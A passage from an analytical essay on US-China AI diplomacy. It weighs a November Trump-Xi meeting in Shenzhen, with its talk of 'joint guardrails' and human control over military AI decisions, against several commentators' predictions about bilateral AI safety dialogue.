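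### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) would have described their White House summit eight weeks earlier almost as well. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

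Welch's low expectations held up well. The leaders were still talking, as Welch had hoped, and had put very little in writing. A better test of the German Marshall Fund's case would be whether the dialogue met by November as planned and whether either government has yet reported an incident to the other. Before the September summit, Chan had quoted Scott Singer of Carnegie as saying that talks on AI get caught in the ups and downs of the wider relationship, so a quarrel over Taiwan or trade could still end them.

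The Shenzhen meeting was also consistent with Lee's account, since neither leader moved toward slowing AI and Xi repeated the phrase whose meaning Lee had questioned. The military agreement, if real, would be weak evidence against reading "control" only as control by the Party, because it concerns whether a person or a machine makes a decision. Kuo's picture of a confident Beijing fits the meeting less well. Xi had now raised human control at both meetings with a president who showed little interest in it, though he may have done so partly to make China look like the responsible power.

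How the presidents treat each other in Shenzhen is almost no test of Zhang's essay, because they can be cordial while engineers are furious. Evidence that she is right would come from what the engineers do, such as whether Chinese researchers keep publishing with American colleagues and attending the same safety workshops.
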